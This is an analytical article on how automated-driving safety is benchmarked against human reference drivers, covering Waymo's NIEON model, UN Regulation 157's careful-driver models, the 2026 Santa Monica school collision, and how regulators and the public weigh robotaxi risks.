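Waymo's reference driver, called NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict"), mostly tests competence. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo uses it before letting new software drive without a person. In simulation, the software and the reference driver face the same emergencies, each started by another road user. The software has to do at least as well as the reference driver across groups of similar emergencies, but not in every one.

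The response time is the most important number in the model. Older models often gave drivers a fixed time, such as 1.25 seconds to react to brake lights ahead, although people react faster when a danger develops faster. Waymo's researchers start the clock at the first sign that contradicts what the driver expects, such as a car braking on an open road. They mark a second point when the danger has become unmistakable. For a car ahead, this is when its image in the driver's view grows faster than a set rate. The time between the two points is the ramp-up time, and for rear-end conflicts the researchers found

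response time = 0.63 + 0.47 × ramp-up time,

in seconds. A driver who sees at once that a crash is coming starts to brake after 0.63 seconds. If the danger takes two seconds to become clear, the driver starts after about 1.6 seconds.

The researchers fitted this line to 36 crashes and near-crashes recorded in volunteers' cars, after removing 15 in which the driver had looked away or was drowsy. Ramp-up time explains only about 30 percent of the variation in response times, so the formula only roughly predicts how any one attentive person would respond. Waymo fitted separate formulas to other data for other kinds of conflict.

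After the response time, the reference driver brakes at up to 8.3 meters per second squared, close to the limit of ordinary tires on dry road. The simulation also tests braking while swerving left and while swerving right, and keeps the best of the three results. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues ran this model on 16 emergencies taken from reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*. Waymo's software avoided 12 of the crashes and the reference driver avoided 10. The difference is small, but the software had the lower risk of serious injury in all six cases where at least one of the two crashed.

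Some of the model's assumptions make the test harder for the software, and others make it easier.

| Assumption | Effect on the comparison |
|---|---|
| The driver is sober and always looking at the danger | Harder for the software, because no real person manages this all the time |
| The driver always picks the best of three maneuvers | Harder, because real people have to guess |
| The driver arrives at the software's own speed and position | Easier, because a person who would have slowed down earlier gets no credit |
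| Another road user creates the danger | Leaves out the software's own errors, such as passing a school bus |
| One response time applies to each situation | Hides the differences between attentive people |

The first assumption is demanding. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) describes an experiment in which about 10 percent of the participants collided with another vehicle without any noticeable reaction, perhaps because they were distracted.

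The third assumption changed the result in one of the Chandler crashes. The real driver had been going slightly under the speed limit, but the reference driver took over at the speed of Waymo's software, which was the limit, and had a higher risk of serious injury. Scanlon and colleagues state that the model does not cover how a driver avoids getting into danger, for example by slowing down where parked cars block the view. In *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving*, Reddy, Nassif and colleagues (2024) similarly complain that virtual testing in general concentrates on avoiding collisions and neglects good driving as a whole.

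European regulators have had trouble with their models too. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping on highways, includes two computer models of a "competent and careful" driver to help decide whether a person could have prevented a given crash. *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) tested both on 38 real near-crashes in which another car cut in and the driver braked in time.

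One model, which takes 1.15 seconds to react and brakes only when a collision is less than two seconds away, crashed in three of the 38 cases. The other usually braked much earlier than the real drivers and was possibly too careful. The test somewhat favors the real drivers because the researchers used only events in which those drivers did not crash, but only three of the 685 cut-ins in the original sample ended in a crash. If regulators relied on a slow model, they could treat a crash as unpreventable when most attentive people would have avoided it.

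### The child in Santa Monica

On January 23, 2026, at about 8:30 a.m., an empty Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the preliminary facts. The car had just dropped off a passenger outside the school and turned onto 24th Street. Five vehicles were waiting at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the fifth, went around its front and ran across the street from behind a Chevrolet Suburban. The Waymo, going 17 mph, braked but hit her with its front right corner. She fell, then walked to the curb with minor injuries.

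The speed limit at that spot was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet before it. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) reports other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. The police said the girl had crossed outside the crosswalk and away from the guard, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*.

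In *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), Waymo wrote that its car slowed to under 6 mph before it hit the girl, and that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The company said the difference demonstrated the "material safety benefit" of its system. The post doesn't give the human response time used to calculate the 14 mph figure.

Koopman objects that this comparison starts too late. A careful driver outside a school at drop-off time expects children to appear between cars, and slows down before one does. Waymo's model covers only the driver's reaction after the child comes into view, and assumes the driver arrives at the robotaxi's speed. Six days earlier, a driver had opened a parked car's door into the path of a Zoox robotaxi, and Zoox called contact "unavoidable". Koopman makes the same criticism of that claim, since a careful person might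 have seen somebody in the parked car and moved over.

The car would probably not have hit the girl if it had kept to the 15 mph limit that applied 40 feet earlier, even with the same software reacting and braking in the same way. This can be roughly checked from Waymo's figures. Braking equally hard over the same distance takes the same amount off the square of a car's speed, whatever its starting speed. Waymo's car slowed from 17 mph to 6 mph, so that amount was 17² − 6², or 253. A car going 15.9 mph, the square root of 253, would have stopped just as it reached her. The girl had also run most of the way across the front of the car, and a slower car would have given her more time to get clear.

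The same arithmetic applies to the human driver in Waymo's comparison. If that person takes one second to start braking at 17 mph, they travel 25 feet in that second, brake for about 4 feet more and hit the girl at 14 mph, so she must have appeared about 29 feet away. At 13 mph, the same person would stop in about 26 feet. If their response time were instead 0.63 seconds, the shortest in Waymo's rear-end formula, they would still stop just in time at 13 mph.

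Waymo's claim and Koopman's objection can therefore both be right. By Waymo's figures, the software reacted about a quarter of a second sooner than an attentive person would have. But an ordinary person driving 4 mph slower would have avoided hitting the girl. Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) reports a similar point from Koopman, that old drivers have much better safety records than young drivers despite having slower reflexes.

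It is less certain that a careful person would have been driving at 13 mph. The Waymo was 8 mph under the limit, and it is easy to say after a crash that the driver should have gone slower. NHTSA is investigating whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" and how Waymo's software is meant to behave near schools. It would help to see the car's video, which Missy Cummings has asked Waymo to release, and to know how fast other people drive past that queue at drop-off time. If most of them go 25 mph, the robotaxi was more careful than most drivers there, though perhaps still not careful enough.

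### Who bears the new risks?

The total-harm and careful-driver standards both leave out who gets hurt. A third position is that people may object when someone else's project puts them in new danger, even if it makes others safer. Schoolchildren, road workers and police officers did not choose to share their bus stops and workplaces with robotaxis, and they seldom profit from them. On this view, a company should have to show that each exposed group is safer on balance, or else remove the new danger.

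| Group | New risk | Old risk that shrinks | What the public record shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schoolchildren | Cars that pass stopped school buses | Drunk, distracted and speeding drivers | 93 percent fewer pedestrian injury crashes, for all ages together |
| Road workers | Cars that enter closed lanes | The same drivers, in work zones | 24 known freeway entries without an injury, but no human rate to compare |
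| Police and emergency crews | Cars that block ambulances or misread hand signals | The same drivers, at the roadside | Individual cases only |

Waymo's cars probably make schoolchildren safer, because they injure far fewer pedestrians than human drivers do, and the company has reported no collision in the school bus incidents covered by its recall. But the pedestrian figures don't separate children from adults, and some of the burden of preventing accidents has moved to other people. Education Week (2026) reports that the Austin district has told its bus drivers to take extra care when they see a Waymo near a scheduled stop.

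We don't know whether self-driving cars are safer for road workers, because Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways. Counting how often the cars enter closed lanes isn't enough to tell either. A fleet that enters them twice as often as people do could still injure fewer workers if its cars slow down and steer around anyone they detect, whereas human drivers who crash through cones may be drunk or looking at a phone.

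Critics of this position reply that almost every safety measure moves some risk from one group to another. If each group could veto a new risk to itself, drunk drivers would kill people whom the vetoed measure would have saved. Those people are just as innocent as the road workers, and are harder to name only because nobody knows in advance who they will be.

That is a good argument against a veto, but the position doesn't require a veto. It requires only that a company not use other people's gains to justify a danger it could easily remove. Keeping robotaxis off a closed freeway ramp doesn't make the people the fleet protects elsewhere any less safe. Where a new risk can't be easily removed, the group that bears it can at least ask for evidence about its own injuries, which none of the operators publishes for road workers or police.

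### Recalls of a fleet that crashes less

US regulators haven't formally chosen between these positions, and their actions combine all three. Federal recalls deal with one fault at a time and don't require proof that the fleet is more dangerous than human drivers. Miller (2026), in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, reported that Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars in June 2026 over ramp closures and construction sites. Waymo's low injury rate did not make the recall unnecessary.

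But cars stay on the road during a software recall. Waymo's fleet kept carrying passengers while engineers worked on the fixes, so the public kept most of the safety benefit. This is close to what someone who judges by total harm would want, as long as the company also avoids the situation that triggers the fault until the fix is ready.

California's DMV grants the permits for driverless cars and can limit where they apply, a power that NHTSA seldom uses. In November it barred Waymo's cars from freeways but left them on city streets. That protects the workers who were exposed and keeps the service running where the evidence for its safety is strongest. But some riders will now travel the same freeways with human drivers, and nobody can say whether that adds injuries without comparing freeway crash rates.

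Regulators' responses have depended on their legal powers as well as on the danger. California stopped freeway driving after 11 entries in six weeks, though nobody was hurt. In Texas, which did not yet require state authorization for robotaxis, 19 illegal passes around schoolchildren led to tickets but no state restriction. The NTSB can only recommend changes. Koopman lists six recommendations it has made on automated vehicles since 2015 for which it rated the response from NHTSA or the Transportation Department unacceptable.

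### Do people forgive machines less than people?

Axios ended its report on Santa Monica by saying that humans so far hold robots to a higher standard than themselves. It cited no survey, so this is a reporter's reading of the debate. IIHS writes that two infamous crashes were enough to reduce public confidence in self-driving cars. This suggests that people react strongly to single events, although human drivers kill more than 100 people on US roads every day without similarly reducing confidence in human driving.

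Neither statement measures how people judge the same error by a person and by a machine, and neither do polls about fear or trust. Someone may refuse to ride in a robotaxi because the technology is unfamiliar and still think that a robotaxi and a person who pass the same bus are equally at fault. To measure judgments of fault separately from fear or trust, a survey would have to describe the same crash to everyone, tell half of them that a person was driving and half that a computer was, and compare the answers.

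Insurers, by contrast, already treat machine error much as RAND did. Axios reports that the insurer Lemonade examined Tesla's data and decided that Full Self-Driving justified a 50 percent rate cut. The lower rate reflects expected claims, whatever their cause. But a person supervises Full Self-Driving, so the rate can't show how an insurer would price the software alone.

If people do judge machines more harshly, that is partly reasonable. When a robotaxi drives past a stopped school bus for no obvious reason, we learn something about thousands of cars that run the same software, and about how well the company tests it, whereas we learn about only one driver when a person makes the same mistake. But people go too far when they trust one operator less because of a crash by another whose software, sensors and crash record are different.
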